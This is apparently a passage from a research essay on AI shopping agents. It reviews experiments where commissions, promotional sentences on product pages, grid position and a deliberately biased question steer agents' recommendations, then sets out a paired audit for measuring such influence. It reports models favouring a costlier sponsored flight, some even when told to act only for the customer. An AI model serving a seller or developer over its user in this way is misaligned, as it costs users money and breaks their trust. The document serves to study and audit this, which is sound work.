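A faithful agent might still consider wealth, though, because wealthier travellers may want better seats. The more expensive recommendations did tend to be better, with more direct flights, higher cabin classes and lower insurance deductibles. This is a good defence of the choices agents made after neutral requests, but not of those they made when asked for the cheapest option.

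The lopsided result for neutral requests does not rule out the defence. An agent that matched each user's budget should also have moved poorer users towards cheaper options, but it could not have moved them far if its default recommendations were already fairly cheap.

An article in ProMarket describes an experiment in which 265 people had €15 to spend on an item of clothing and could keep whatever was left. Those who took advice from a chatbot tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), as summarised by Li, reports two experiments with 2,012 people in which a persuasive chatbot greatly increased the number who chose sponsored e-books. The researchers then measured how much people valued their chosen book by offering them a choice between it and $1, and found no significant drop.

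Neither result, as reported, compares rich and poor buyers, but researchers could easily adapt the second method to study wealthier travellers by offering them either the ticket the agent recommended or a cheaper one plus the difference in cash. If most of them kept the recommended ticket, the agent probably judged their preferences well, but if most took the cash, it was recommending a ticket they didn't want at that price.

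### Ratings, prices and nudges

Other experiments vary what the agent sees about the products instead of what it knows about the user. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two similar products in an online shop, with no stated user preferences. In some trials they added a sentence to one product's page, such as a claim that it was a best seller. These sentences raised Claude Sonnet 4's chance of choosing the product by 37 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 30 human participants. When the two products had the same price and rating, the effect on Claude Sonnet 4 was 56 points. A seller can therefore take a large part of the slack by adding one sentence.

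Stating a preference changed this sharply. For example, when Cherep and colleagues told six of the models that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the added sentences almost disappeared. When they said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the models followed them nearly every time and paid little attention to price and ratings. One line in the brief can protect a principal on the issue it mentions, but it may also lead the agent to neglect other issues.

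Instructions do not always remove an influence on an agent's choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents eight products in a grid and shuffled their positions. All three models in the main experiment favoured the top row, and telling an agent to ignore position did not significantly reduce this bias. Telling it that the user was price-sensitive made it respond more to price but left the position effect in place. The agents also made choices outside the passing set. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

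Influences of different strengths can lead an agent to pick a product equally often. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, raised the price of the product that carried a promotional sentence until the agent chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, so they would score about the same on a share-taken measure. But the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

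Paying extra for a product that 10,000 customers have chosen may be sensible, because popularity is some evidence of quality. It is harder to defend paying extra for a product because its page reports that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, while the other product's page reports that 1 in 10 returns it. The return rate is the same, so the more expensive product is dominated if the two are otherwise equal. Buecheler and colleagues found that this difference in wording produced one of the largest premiums.

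An agent can cause any of these effects without intending to. One that favours the top row benefits whichever seller the platform puts there. An agent can also help the other side while representing its user faithfully. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave an AI buyer a description of its user, such as a consultant who travels a lot, but no budget. Another model then read the buyer's conversation with a seller and estimated the most the user would pay. On average, its estimates rose by a dollar for each extra dollar the user would pay. They rose by only 21 cents when the buyer had a budget to keep secret and no description. The buyer in the first case broke no instruction, since representing a consultant included asking the questions a consultant would ask. A seller could gain by using such estimates to set prices, although the experiment measured only the estimates.

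### When the developer earns a commission

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a change in probability:

influence = P(product chosen, with the intervention) − P(product chosen, without it)

For a seller that either makes the sale or doesn't, this is the numerator of the share taken. Qiu and Mei also reviewed the major AI products' advertising policies as of May 2026. The products that carried paid advertisements labelled them and kept them separate from the model's answer. None disclosed selling influence over the answer. The following experiments therefore show what could happen rather than known company practice.

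*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by asking them to recommend one of two flights. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, models recommended it to wealthier users 64% of the time and to poorer users 49%.

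If the flights are otherwise equal, the more expensive one is dominated, so these agents went beyond the slack and an auditor could fault them without knowing the user's trade-offs. Telling agents to act only for the customer did not always help. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

Li's experiment comes closer to measuring the slack, because each of its two products is better on a different feature. One model asks the shopper a question, and a second model, which doesn't know who the sponsor is, recommends a product. In 40 test cases, telling the first model that the platform would benefit from one product changed no recommendations. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strongest feature and leave out the rival's raised the sponsor's sales from 16 to 28.

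In eight of the 40 cases the shopper could afford neither product, so the sponsor could have made at most 32 sales. The sponsor therefore took at least 12 of the 16 extra sales available, or at least 75%. This result came from a deliberate attack on a very simple shop, so it shows how much can be taken with a biased question rather than what agents usually take.

### A paired audit

Most of this evidence comes from purchases from fixed lists, not negotiations. A negotiating delegate can also give value away by failing to ask for better terms, so its share could be higher or lower. An auditor could measure it with the comparison suggested earlier, which changes only the developer's commission:

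1. Choose scenarios in which the developer has slack. Fix the available deals, the principal's brief and the counterparty's script.
2. Run each scenario without a commission to get the baseline.
3. Run it again with a commission on some deals, and tell the delegate about it as a developer would.
4. Value the deals from both runs at the same commission rates, and subtract the first total from the second. Divide by the most the developer could have gained over the baseline.
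5. Report separately how often the delegate signed a deal outside the passing set in each version.

The auditor should also move the commission to different deals in some runs. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsored airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a brand could not explain the result. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents on platforms that favour certain products, keeps the catalogue identical across conditions and also picks the favoured products at random. But it never favours the product that is best for the user. An audit of slack should include some runs in which the favoured deal is also the principal's best, as Li's experiment does, because a developer can profit from such a deal.

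#### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the price weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer earns €40 from B and €10 from C. The delegate signs B in 50% of runs without the commission and 65% with it, and signs C in the rest. The developer's average gain, valued at the same rates, rises by €4.50, from €25 to €29.50. It could have risen by €15, to €40, so the share taken is 30%.

Suppose also that the delegate switches from C to B in 20% of pairs and from B to C in 5%. The auditor then needs about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the two runs in a pair are no more alike than any other two runs, the auditor needs about 170 pairs, or about 690 to detect a share of 15%.

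The 85 runs should cover as many different scenarios as possible, because 85 runs of one contract would reveal little about others. Buecheler and colleagues warn that their margins of error may be too narrow because they used only six pairs of products in each condition.

This comparison misses any habit that the delegate shows both with and without the commission. If the developer may have trained the delegate to favour a business partner, the auditor can swap the suppliers' names between packages and see whether the delegate's choice follows the name or the terms.
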